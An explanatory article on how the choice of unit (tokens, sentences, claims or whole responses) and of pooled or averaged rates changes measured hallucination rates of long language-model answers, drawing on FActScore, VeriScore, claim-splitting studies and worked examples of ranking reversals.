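# Choosing the unit of analysis when measuring error rates of long model outputs

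## What an error rate of a long answer counts

When a language model writes a biography or explains a medical condition, its answer usually contains both correct and incorrect statements. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of places where an error could have occurred. The unit of analysis is whatever the denominator counts, which can be tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write), sentences, factual claims or whole responses.

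Developers often publish such a fraction as a "hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Rates with this name use at least four different denominators. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, gives the percentage of factual claims that contain a minor or major error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses that contain any error. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from an independent testing firm, divides by the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The GPT-5 card also divides by all questions asked when it reports results on SimpleQA, a set of questions with short answers, where it lists a "hallucination rate" of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.55 for gpt-5-thinking.

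### Dividing by the questions a model fails to answer correctly

The AA-Omniscience denominator is the least intuitive of these. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) tests both how many facts a model can recall and whether it abstains (declines to answer) when it doesn't know. It tests both because, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, benchmarks that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones push laboratories to build models that attempt every question.

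Each answer is correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The fraction excludes correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it fails to produce the right one.

On the current version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it at maximum reasoning effort in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%. Those two figures predate an October revision that removed saturated questions. Removing a question that a model answered correctly lowers the model's accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate,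 so the revision should change these rates less than it changes the accuracy scores.

A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of all questions it answers incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones per hundred questions, so Fable answered about 22 of every hundred incorrectly. Dividing those 22 by the 32 questions without a correct answer gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, about three times the share of all questions it answered incorrectly.

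The same grades can produce different error rates, depending on the denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) breaks down the SimpleQA results for two small models. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The first row below gives OpenAI's figures, and the other two are calculated from them by division.

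| Wrong answers divided by | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The newer model does better in every row, but its lead is much smaller in the middle row, where the denominator excludes abstentions, so the model gets no credit for them.

### Grading a long answer

A grader has one answer to mark for a short question but must do more work before marking a long answer. The usual procedure has four steps.

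The grader, now usually another language model, first splits the answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be checked as true or false. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prize. The grader then looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a web search, and labels the claim by comparing it with the evidence. Here the first two claims are right and the third is wrong, because Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and her 1911 prize was for chemistry. The last step, aggregation, combines the labels from all the responses into one number. For this sentence, the error rate could be one in three if the unit is the claim, or 100% if the unit is the sentence.

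OpenAI's procedure for the public prompts in its GPT-5 tests is typical. One instance of its o3 model lists every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Other instances receive the claims in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and response. They browse the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure.

This way of grading goes back to *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, had annotators break the texts into "atomic facts" and check each one against Wikipedia, and then built a model-based version of this process. Wei and colleagues (2024) extended the idea beyond biographies with SAFE, which checks claims through Google Search, and LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both methods extract everything in a text, including opinions and figures of speech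 that no search could settle. Their grader, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns such as "he" or "it" with names.

In 2026, the standard method is still to decompose an answer into claims, search for evidence and verify the claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes existing graders in general this way, and *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account. VeriScore remains in use, often with a newer model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it on GPT-5. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) also uses VeriScore to compare the long answers of models trained by five different methods. The newer graders mostly rearrange the steps to save money or avoid splitting errors. EAVer handles related claims together and needs about 3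 searches per answer, compared with about 19 for VeriScore. ElementCheck verifies simple sentences whole and splits only the complicated ones.

### What the grader calls wrong

The label "wrong" deserves some suspicion, because it often means that the grader found no support for the claim. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The annotators labeled 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive, in many cases because the search results didn't mention part of the claim. VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class, so the error rate for this sample is 45%, of which contradictions make up less than 3 percentage points.

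FActScore's annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, and the published label shares add up to the published scores only if irrelevant facts count as failures. For PerplexityAI, the one system of the three that used a search engine, 28.5% of facts failed. About 12% were unsupported by Wikipedia and about 16% were irrelevant, often because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person. More than half of PerplexityAI's apparent error rate therefore comes from irrelevant facts, which may well have been true.

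Graders also make mistakes. OpenAI reports 75% agreement between its grader and human checkers on claims from ChatGPT conversations, and says that when they disagreed, the grader had more often correctly spotted an error. By contrast, VeriScore's error rates are probably too high, at least on the material Amatya and colleagues tested. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

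Even the number of claims varies between runs of the grader. In the same study, two runs over the same responses returned identical lists of claims less than half the time. A response's token count stays the same as long as the tokenizer does.

### Notation and the four rates

Suppose a test collects $N$ responses from one system. Response $i$ has $t_i$ tokens, $s_i$ sentences and $n_i$ claims, and the grader marks $k_i$ of those claims as wrong. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues graded, for example, averaged 154.5 tokens (split at white space, so really words), 7.9 sentences and 34.7 claims.

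| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level error rate | $R_{\text{tok}} = \sum k_i / \sum t_i$ | wrong claims per token, usually multiplied by 1,000 |
| Sentence-level error rate | $R_{\text{sent}} = \sum k_i / \sum s_i$ | wrong claims per sentence |
| Claim-level error rate | $R_{\text{claim}} = \sum k_i / \sum n_i$ | share of checked claims that are wrong |
| Response-level error rate | $R_{\text{resp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}[k_i \geq 1]$ | share of responses with at least one wrong claim |
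| Errors per response | $E = \frac{1}{N}\sum k_i$ | mean number of wrong claims in a response |

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[k_i \geq 1]$ equals 1 when response $i$ has at least one wrong claim and 0 when it has none. All sums run over the $N$ responses.

The claim-level error rate is one minus factual precision, the quantity that FActScore and its successors report. Neither this rate nor the response-level rate can exceed 100%, but the sentence-level rate can, because one sentence may contain several wrong claims. In ChatGPT's biographies, for example, about 42% of claims failed, which is roughly 14 or 15 failed claims per biography, 1.8 per sentence and 94 per thousand words. Some researchers instead report the share of sentences that contain any wrong claim. That share can't exceed 100%, but $k_i$ and $s_i$ are not enough to compute it, because it depends on how the wrong claims are spread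 over the sentences.

Unlike the other four measures in the table, which add up wrong claims, the response-level rate $R_{\text{resp}}$ counts a response with ten wrong claims the same as a response with one. Researchers can partly offset this by restricting $k_i$ to serious errors, as the GPT-5 card does when it reports the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim.

### Pooled and averaged rates

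There is one more choice to make, and published descriptions often blur it. With claims as the unit, a pooled rate adds up all the wrong claims in the test and divides by all the claims. An averaged rate works out the error rate of each response first and then takes the mean:

$$R_{\text{claim}} = \frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{claim}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

If one response contains 2 claims, another contains 20, and each has 1 wrong claim, pooling the claims gives an error rate of 2 out of 22, or 9%. Averaging the two responses' error rates, 50% and 5%, gives 27.5%. Both figures are calculated from the same grader labels.

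The gap comes from the weights. In the pooled rate the long response carries 20/22 of the weight, and in the averaged rate it carries half. More generally, writing $r_i = k_i/n_i$ for the error rate of one response and $\bar{n}$ for the mean number of claims,

$$R_{\text{claim}} - \bar{R}_{\text{claim}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_i, r_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

where the covariance is positive if responses with more claims tend to have higher error rates and negative if they tend to have lower ones. The two rates coincide when the number of claims and the error rate are uncorrelated. In the example the long response is the cleaner one, so pooling gives the lower number.

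Min and colleagues define FActScore as an averaged score: the precision of each response, averaged over the responses in which the model did not abstain. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), an open-source version of the metric, describes the score as supported facts divided by the total number of facts, which, read literally, is a pooled score. VeriScore also averages over responses, but its main metric, F1@K, additionally penalizes answers that contain too few supported claims.

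An averaged rate needs a rule for responses without any claims, because $k_i/n_i$ is then zero divided by zero. The choice of rule can change the result greatly. FAITH, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, had trained its model towards one-word answers, and on a set of general fact-seeking instructions the grader found only 0.1 claims per response. The model's precision was 0.101 when responses without claims were scored as zero and 0.781 when they were left out, which correspond to error rates of 90% and 22% for the same text. A pooled rate doesn't need such a rule, since a response with no claims adds nothing to either sum, but for the same reason it doesn't show that most of the responses had no claims.

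More ordinary systems show a gap too. Amatya and colleagues tested a Llama model on 490 biographies before and after training it with FLAME, another of the five methods. They report averaged precision, again scoring empty responses as zero, which gives error rates of 64.9% for the untrained model and 66.2% for FLAME. Their table also lists the mean number of claims and of supported claims per response (27.6 and 12.0 for the untrained model, 23.5 and 10.6 for FLAME), which gives pooled error rates of 56.5% and 54.9%. The pooled rates are lower by 8.4 and 11.3 points entirely because the responses are weighted differently, and they put FLAME slightly ahead. The difference between the two averaged rates was not statistically significant, so the change of order is weak evidence about FLAME.

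## Tokens, sentences and claims as units of measurement

The formulas above take the numbers of tokens, sentences and claims in a response as given. One way to judge a unit is by whether two careful graders would get the same count from the same text. They would agree on the number of tokens if they used the same tokenizer, and would mostly agree on the number of sentences, but they would often disagree on the number of claims. Claims are still the usual unit for long answers, because a factual error is a false statement, and neither a token nor a sentence corresponds to one statement.

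### Tokens and marked spans

A tokenizer is a fixed program, so anyone who runs it on a text gets the same count. But different models use different tokenizers. If one splits an answer into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250, the same five errors come to 5 per thousand tokens with the first and 4 with the second. The gap is wider between languages. Most tokenizers suit English best and split many other languages into shorter pieces, so a Burmese paragraph can take several times as many tokens as its English translation, which makes the same mistakes look several times rarer. Evaluators can run one tokenizer over all systems' answers, or count words between spaces as Min and colleagues did. Neither method makes error rates comparable across languages, and the second doesn't work for Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

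The numerator is harder to define than the denominator. The token-level rate $R_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of wrong claims per token, but some researchers count wrong tokens (those inside an error) instead, so they have to decide where each error begins and ends.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had annotators check nearly 18,000 responses from six models, which answered questions, described businesses and summarized news using documents in the prompt. The annotators marked each span of text that the documents contradicted or didn't support. Two annotators worked on each response independently, and they agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level.

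An example in RAGTruth shows that the boundaries of an error can be unclear. The source text recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model recommended going "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotation covers all eleven words. An editor could fix the mistake by changing only the two numbers. The error can therefore be counted as two words or eleven, and the word-level error rate changes more than fivefold depending on the choice. *Enoki* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, describes such broad annotation as frequent.

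The number of tokens counted as wrong can depend heavily on how many annotators must agree. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several annotators marked the spans they considered wrong in each answer. For the same error, some marked only the main noun, others the noun phrase and others the whole sentence. The average number of wrong tokens per answer was 195 when 50% of the annotators had to agree that a token was wrong, 87 when 75% had to agree, and 30 when all of them did.

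Liu and colleagues then asked 40 people to correct the answers in a word processor, and counted the deleted words as errors. This gave 269, 226 and 157 wrong tokens at the same three thresholds. Agreement about individual tokens rose from 0.46 to 0.76, where 1 is complete agreement. Some of the improvement under the strictest threshold probably comes from having fewer annotators, since four people corrected each answer while up to six had marked it, and a smaller group is more likely to be unanimous. But rewriting also seems to give annotators a clearer task, because the corrected sentence has to make sense.

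Even after agreeing on which spans are wrong, researchers need a rule for turning them into token labels. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring models through their internal activity, labels a token as wrong if any of its characters overlaps a wrong span, using each model's own tokenizer. *CORTEX* (2026), another detector, had only sentence labels for one of its datasets and marked every token of a wrong sentence as wrong. If a sentence of 25 tokens contains one wrong year, the first rule might give one wrong token, while the second gives 25. Rough labels may be good enough to train a detector, but error rates computed under the two rules are not comparable.

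Counting spans avoids the question of how long an error is. Niu and colleagues report "hallucination density", the number of wrong spans per hundred words, which is similar to $R_{\text{tok}}$. Graders still have to decide whether two neighbouring mistakes form one span or two. Span-level data are also scarce. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a span-level dataset, lists only RAGTruth and one dataset from 2021 as earlier benchmarks with human-marked spans across several kinds of task.

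Graders who judge whole responses don't have to divide them into units, but their agreement depends heavily on the material. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers with known correct ones, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), three annotators judged whether answers were faithful to source documents, and a similar statistic was only 0.46. These were hard cases, because the researchers had deliberately picked answers that overlapped little with the human-written ones.

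### Precedents in translation and speech recognition

Translation evaluators have long dealt with the same problem. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, an evaluator marks each error in a translation, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates its severity. Each severity carries penalty points, commonly 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. An error adds its points once, whether the evaluator marked a word or a whole phrase. The evaluator then divides the total by the number of words, often scaling the result to 1,000 words, or by the number of segments, which are usually sentences of the source text. If a translation of 1,000 words and 40 segments contains two major and five minor errors, it gets 15 points, which is 15 per 1,000 words or 0.375 per segment.

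Speech recognition has a word-level rate and a sentence-level rate. The word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in a human transcript. The sentence error rate is the share of sentences with at least one such error. Suppose two systems transcribe 100 sentences of ten words each. One makes 50 errors, all within 10 sentences, and the other makes 30 errors in 30 different sentences. The first has a word error rate of 5% and a sentence error rate of 10%, and the second has 3% and 30%. For languages without spaces between words, researchers usually count characters instead.

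In both fields, every system has the same denominator, because the segments come from the source text and $N$ comes from the transcript. (This is true of an MQM rate per thousand words only if the evaluator counts source words.) A translation system therefore can't lower its errors per segment by adding easy segments. Graders of long answers lack this advantage. A model that writes a biography determines how many words, sentences and claims it contains, and therefore the denominator of its own error rate.

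### Sentences

A simple program can count sentences, but a sentence can contain several claims. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues graded, sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% mixed supported and unsupported claims. A yes-or-no label can't describe such a sentence. Some earlier researchers added a "partially supported" label, which Min and colleagues criticized as subjective and prone to disagreement. Others counted a sentence as right only if everything in it was right.

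Under the strict rule, a sentence counts as an error if any part of it is false. A sentence with one false statement and four true ones therefore has an error rate of 100%, but the same statements written as five sentences would have a rate of 20%. This means a system's writing style affects its score. The strict rule can also exaggerate differences between topics. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's score was 50% lower in relative terms for obscure people than for well-known ones when the unit was claims, and 64% lower when it was sentences.

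Sentence-level error rates also depend on punctuation and formatting. One answer in Liu and colleagues' study describes Andrei Konchalovsky as a Russian director, screenwriter and producer, then lists three films. The Chinese original is a single sentence, while the English translation in the paper has two. If a grader accepted the description and rejected all three film credits, the sentence-level error rate would be 100% in Chinese and 50% in English. If the model had put the films in a bulleted list, a program that treats each bullet as a sentence would count three wrong sentences out of four, or out of five if it also counted the line introducing the list. Headings, tables and abbreviations such as "Dr." cause similar problems. An evaluator can keep the counting consistent by choosing one splitting program in advance, but its conventions will still give some layouts lower error rates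 than others.

### Claims and how finely to cut them

Claims avoid the problem of mixed sentences, but a model or a person has to produce them, and there is no single correct way to split a sentence into claims. In the sentence "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician born in Paris in 1815", the birthplace is wrong, since Lovelace was born in London, and the rest is right. Here are four reasonable ways to split it.

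| Claims about Ada Lovelace | Wrong claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| was an English mathematician; was born in Paris in 1815 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| was an English mathematician; was born in Paris; was born in 1815 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| was English; was a mathematician; was born; was born in Paris; was born in 1815 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| was a mathematician; was an English mathematician; was born in 1815; was born in Paris; was born in Paris in 1815 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

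Finer splitting doesn't always lower the rate. What matters is whether it multiplies the right claims or the wrong ones. Suppose a finer splitter turns each right claim into $a$ right claims on average and each wrong claim into $b$ wrong ones. A pooled error rate $R$ then becomes $R'$, where

$$\frac{R'}{1-R'} = \frac{b}{a} \cdot \frac{R}{1-R}$$

From the second row to the third, the two right claims become four and the wrong one is not split, so $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and the rate falls from 1/3 to 1/5. The equation also shows that a change of splitter can reorder two systems only if $b/a$ differs between them, meaning that the change affects their text differently.

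In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split 6,000 existing biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, into claims using seven methods. Six methods prompted a language model with different instructions or worked examples. The seventh, PredPatt, derived claims from a grammatical parse of each sentence, and a language model then turned them into fluent English. Across the seven methods, the mean number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the mean share of supported claims ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

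PredPatt accounts for most of that second range. The other six splitters gave mean scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The coarsest splitter and the finest one, which produced more than twice as many claims, both gave 33.0%. So for these biographies, finer splitting increased the numbers of right and wrong claims by about the same proportion.

The choice of splitter affects the number of errors much more than their share of claims. For GPT-4's biographies, the coarsest splitter produced 36.2 claims per biography, with 54.8% supported, and the finest produced 77.7, with 51.1% supported. That is roughly 16 unsupported claims per biography versus 38, for identical text. Switching from the coarsest splitter to the finest therefore more than doubles errors per response, per sentence and per thousand tokens, but changes the share of claims that are unsupported by less than 4 points.

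The top rankings were fairly stable across splitters. GPT-4 came first under all six prompted splitters but fell to third under PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. PredPatt made more mistakes on some systems' text than on others. Wanner and colleagues checked each claim against the sentence it came from and found that the sentence supported 94% of PredPatt's claims for Alpaca 65B but only 83% for GPT-4, so GPT-4 lost points for statements it had never made. In one case, PredPatt extracted the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees.

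When models score closer together, smaller details of the splitting method can change their ranking. With the original FActScore prompt, Vicuna 7B led Vicuna 13B by 35.2% to 34.1%. With fewer worked examples in the same prompt, Vicuna 13B led by 35.7% to 34.9%. When Wanner and colleagues removed claims that the original sentence didn't support, the 13B model scored higher with all seven splitters, usually by about 3 points. This is probably because the data included refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which the splitters still processed as if they contained claims. The researchers recommend this filter generally, and it seems to matter more than the exact wording of the splitting instruction.

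A splitter can also miss claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in peer reviews, compared extractors by F1, which combines the share of extracted claims that are valid with the share of the text's claims that the extractor found. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.707, o4-mini scored 0.895 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.915, mostly because the small model missed more claims. *Peerify* used Qwen3-4B anyway because it was cheaper. Missed claims change the measured error rate unless they are wrong as often as the claims that the extractor finds.

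The model that verifies claims can change a ranking, as the extractor can. Lage and Ostermann compared three complete grading pipelines on biographies from ten models. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by 73.1 to 71.6 in the first pipeline, lost by 59.9 to 60.4 in the second and won by 50.1 to 46.5 in the third. The first two pipelines used the same extractor, so the swap must have come from the verifier. The order of the other eight models never changed, and the third pipeline's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those of each of the others. Pipelines can thus produce nearly the same ranking of widely spaced systems while their accuracy scores for any one system differ by more than 20 points.

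### Dependent, repeated and uncheckable claims

The claim-level error rate treats claims as separate items, but many depend on each other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked to name the first film David Sandberg directed. The model answered *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added that "this film" won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. Sandberg's first film was *Lights Out*. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but for another director. A grader that replaces "this film" with the title will mark the prize claim as right, while one that replaces it with "Sandberg's first film" will mark it as wrong. The person who corrected this answer deleted the sentence about the prize.

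Min and colleagues had annotators label a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim. The rule is sensible, but it requires graders to trace the dependence, which they can't do if they see each claim alone. Very small claims make this worse because they carry little context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, therefore tried checking each small claim a second time with the full original statement in view. It draws on Gunjal and Durrett's 2024 idea of "molecular facts", which keep enough context to stand alone while staying as short as possible.

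Overlapping claims also cause one mistake to be counted several times. Wanner and colleagues noticed that some splitters build claims up in steps, as in the last row of the Lovelace table, where the wrong birthplace appears twice. They traced this to the worked examples in the prompt. Splitting this way penalizes an early, basic mistake more than a mistake in a late detail, because more claims repeat it.

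Models repeat themselves, for instance when a closing paragraph restates the introduction. Amatya and colleagues point out that VeriScore gives credit for repeated claims. Merging claims with the same meaning is one alternative, but it requires someone to judge which paraphrases are equivalent. *EviGraph* (2026), which grades papers written by AI research agents, avoids this judgment by merging two claims only if they come from exactly the same stretch of text. A statement that appears in both the abstract and the conclusion therefore counts twice. This rule is easy to reproduce, and arguably fair if a reader meets the statement twice, but it lets repeated true statements lower the error rate.

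Opinions and other uncheckable statements can also end up among the claims. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, about five were subjective. VeriScore and the newer grader *TriQua* (2026) aim to extract only verifiable statements, which *TriQua* then breaks into simple relations. Extractors still make mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two team members label 300 of VeriScore's claims, and both judged that 24 (8%) were not claims at all. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so the rate in ordinary output may differ.

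### True claims in a false paragraph

A paragraph can also mislead when every claim in it is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football coach. The model gave Hanley the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the coach's death year, 1970. The biography describes a person who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

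To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave five models retrieved Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. They also proposed a corrected score, D-FActScore, which works in three steps:

1. Group the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
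2. Find the one real person who best matches each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that person's page only.

A biography of John Hemming that mixed three people had an ordinary score of 100% and a corrected score of 71%. Both scores were 87% when a model clearly separated two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president and a politician. In human grading, the corrected scores were 8% to 16% lower than the ordinary ones for the models that mixed people up. ChatGPT handled the shared names much better than the four open models.

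Chiang and Lee chose these names because they were ambiguous, so the gap should be smaller for ordinary prompts. Splitting the text more finely still wouldn't help, because the error lies in how the claims are combined. A grader has to keep track of which claims belong together, as it would for a medical answer that joined the dose of one drug to the side effects of another.

### What evaluators can hold constant

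The simplest precaution is to use the same extractor for every system in a comparison. EviGraph also fixes the extractor's model version, settings, random seed and method of splitting documents into chunks. It allows a retry only if the output is malformed, which prevents anyone from rerunning a valid extraction to get a more favorable denominator. Fixing the extractor keeps the definition of a claim the same across systems, but PredPatt's results show that the same extractor can still make more mistakes on one system's prose than on another's.

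Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but not necessarily representative, because another run could have produced a different list of claims. Amatya and colleagues got different lists for most of the responses they graded twice. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) examined a related task, in which a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments. One run found 78 issues and another found 83, but only 63 appeared in both. The runs segmented 30 of the judgments identically. The F1 between the two runs was 78.3%, compared with 88.1% between two human experts. Similar claim counts therefore don't prove that two extractions found the same claims. Evaluators can extract claims several times, average the error rates and report how much they vary. If the difference between two systems is smaller than this variation, it is weak evidence about which one is more accurate.

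Reporting the mean number of claims per response takes almost no effort. Amatya and colleagues do this for every method they tested and ask others to do the same. Wanner and colleagues' figures show why it helps. If one laboratory reports 16 errors per biography and another reports 38, readers who also see that the first counted 36 claims and the second 78 can tell that both may have graded the same text.

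## Why per-token, per-claim and per-response rates rank systems differently

Even if graders agreed on where every claim begins and ends and which claims are wrong, different units could still rank the same systems differently, because systems vary in how many claims they make and how many words they use. One model might answer a question with ten facts and another with thirty, and one might use eighty words where another uses several hundred. Switching units multiplies each system's error rate by a factor that depends on how it writes. If those factors differ enough between two systems, the change can reverse their order.

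### Converting one rate into another

For pooled rates, the conversion factors follow from the definitions. Write $\bar{n} = \sum n_i / N$ for the mean number of claims per response. Then

$$E = \frac{\sum k_i}{N} = \frac{\sum k_i}{\sum n_i} \cdot \frac{\sum n_i}{N} = R_{\text{claim}} \cdot \bar{n}$$

so errors per response equal the claim-level error rate times the number of claims per response. By the same reasoning,

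$$1000\,R_{\text{tok}} = R_{\text{claim}} \cdot D, \qquad D = 1000\,\frac{\sum n_i}{\sum t_i}$$

where $D$ is the claim density, the number of claims per 1,000 tokens. The sentence-level rate is the claim-level rate times the mean number of claims per sentence.

For example, the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues graded contained 225 claims per thousand words. Multiplying this density by the failure rate gives the earlier figure of about 94 failed claims per thousand words.

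The first equation also helps explain why errors per response fell. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the Llama model made 15.6 unsupported claims per biography before FLAME training and 12.9 afterwards, a drop of 17%. The number of claims fell by 15% and the pooled claim-level rate by only 3%, so nearly all of the improvement in errors per response came from making fewer claims.

An averaged rate doesn't convert this way. For the earlier pair of responses with one error each, multiplying the averaged rate of 27.5% by the mean of 11 claims gives about 3 errors per response, but the true number is 1. Anyone converting a published rate should first check whether it is pooled.

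### The share of responses with an error

The response-level rate needs an assumption about how errors fall. The simplest is that each claim is wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. A claim is then right with probability $1-p$, all $n$ claims in a response are right with probability $(1-p)^n$, and

$$R_{\text{resp}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table shows how quickly this grows with the number of claims.

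| Claims per response | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When $np$ is well below 1, the response-level rate is close to $np$, the expected number of errors, so halving the claim-level rate roughly halves the response-level rate. When $np$ is large, nearly every response has an error, and even big gains in accuracy barely change the response-level rate. At 100 claims per response, cutting the claim-level rate from 10% to 5% lowers the response-level rate by less than one percentage point.

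This compression affects real comparisons. The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card shows claim-level error rates on FActScore biographies of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI gives no response-level rate for this test, but if each biography had 35 claims, about as many as ChatGPT's did in 2023, and errors were independent, about 30% of gpt-5-thinking's biographies and 87% of o3's would contain at least one error. The ratio between the two models' error rates would fall from nearly six to one per claim to about three to one per response.

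Real answers vary in length, which lowers the response-level rate below what the formula gives for the mean length. With $p$ = 5%, a system whose responses all have 10 claims makes an error in 40% of them, while a system that alternates between 2 and 18 claims makes one in 35%. Errors also tend to occur together in the same answers, which usually lowers the rate further.

### The condition for a reversal

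Let systems A and B have claim-level error rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and mean numbers of claims $n_A$ and $n_B$. A is more accurate per claim and still makes more errors per response when

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} > \frac{p_B}{p_A} > 1$$

The second inequality means that A has the lower claim-level error rate. The first means that the factor by which A's answers contain more claims than B's is larger than the factor by which B's error rate exceeds A's. If A gets 5% of claims wrong and B gets 6% wrong, the order flips once A makes over 20% more claims per answer than B. If the rates are 1% and 5%, it flips only when A makes more than five times as many. Reversals are therefore most likely between systems of similar accuracy, which are usually the ones people want to rank.

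System A has a lower error rate than B per claim but a higher one per token when $D_A/D_B > p_B/p_A > 1$, which is the same condition as before with claim densities in place of claim counts. Per-token rates therefore put a system that writes compactly at a disadvantage.

For the response-level rate with independent errors, the condition becomes

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} > \frac{\ln(1-p_B)}{\ln(1-p_A)}$$

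which is slightly harder to meet. For claim-level rates of 5% and 8%, A must write 1.63 times as many claims as B before it has more responses with an error, compared with 1.60 times before it makes more errors per response. For 10% and 20%, the thresholds are 2.12 and 2. Between the two thresholds, A makes more errors in total but leaves more of its responses free of them.

### Three systems, four orders

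In the invented example below, three systems answer the same questions. System A writes ordinary prose, system B writes a list of short sentences with one fact each, and system C writes long sentences that contain little information. No sentence contains more than one error, so the sentence-level rate is also the share of sentences with an error.

| | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
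| Tokens per response | 400 | 80 | 600 | |
| Sentences per response | 20 | 10 | 10 | |
| Claims per response | 30 | 10 | 12 | |
| Errors per response | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B, C, A |
| Errors per 1,000 tokens | 3.75 | 10 | 1.5 | C, A, B |
| Sentence-level error rate | 7.5% | 8% | 9% | A, B, C |
| Claim-level error rate | 5% | 8% | 7.5% | A, C, B |
| Response-level error rate | 60% | 45% | 50% | B, C, A |

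Every system ranks first under at least one unit and last under at least one other, so an evaluator who wanted a particular system to win could choose a defensible unit that ranks it first.

Claim density explains the per-token order. A makes 75 claims per 1,000 tokens, B makes 125 and C makes 20. C's claims are wrong one and a half times as often as A's, but C makes so few that it has fewer than half as many errors per token. B's claims are only slightly less reliable than C's, but its error rate per token is nearly seven times C's.

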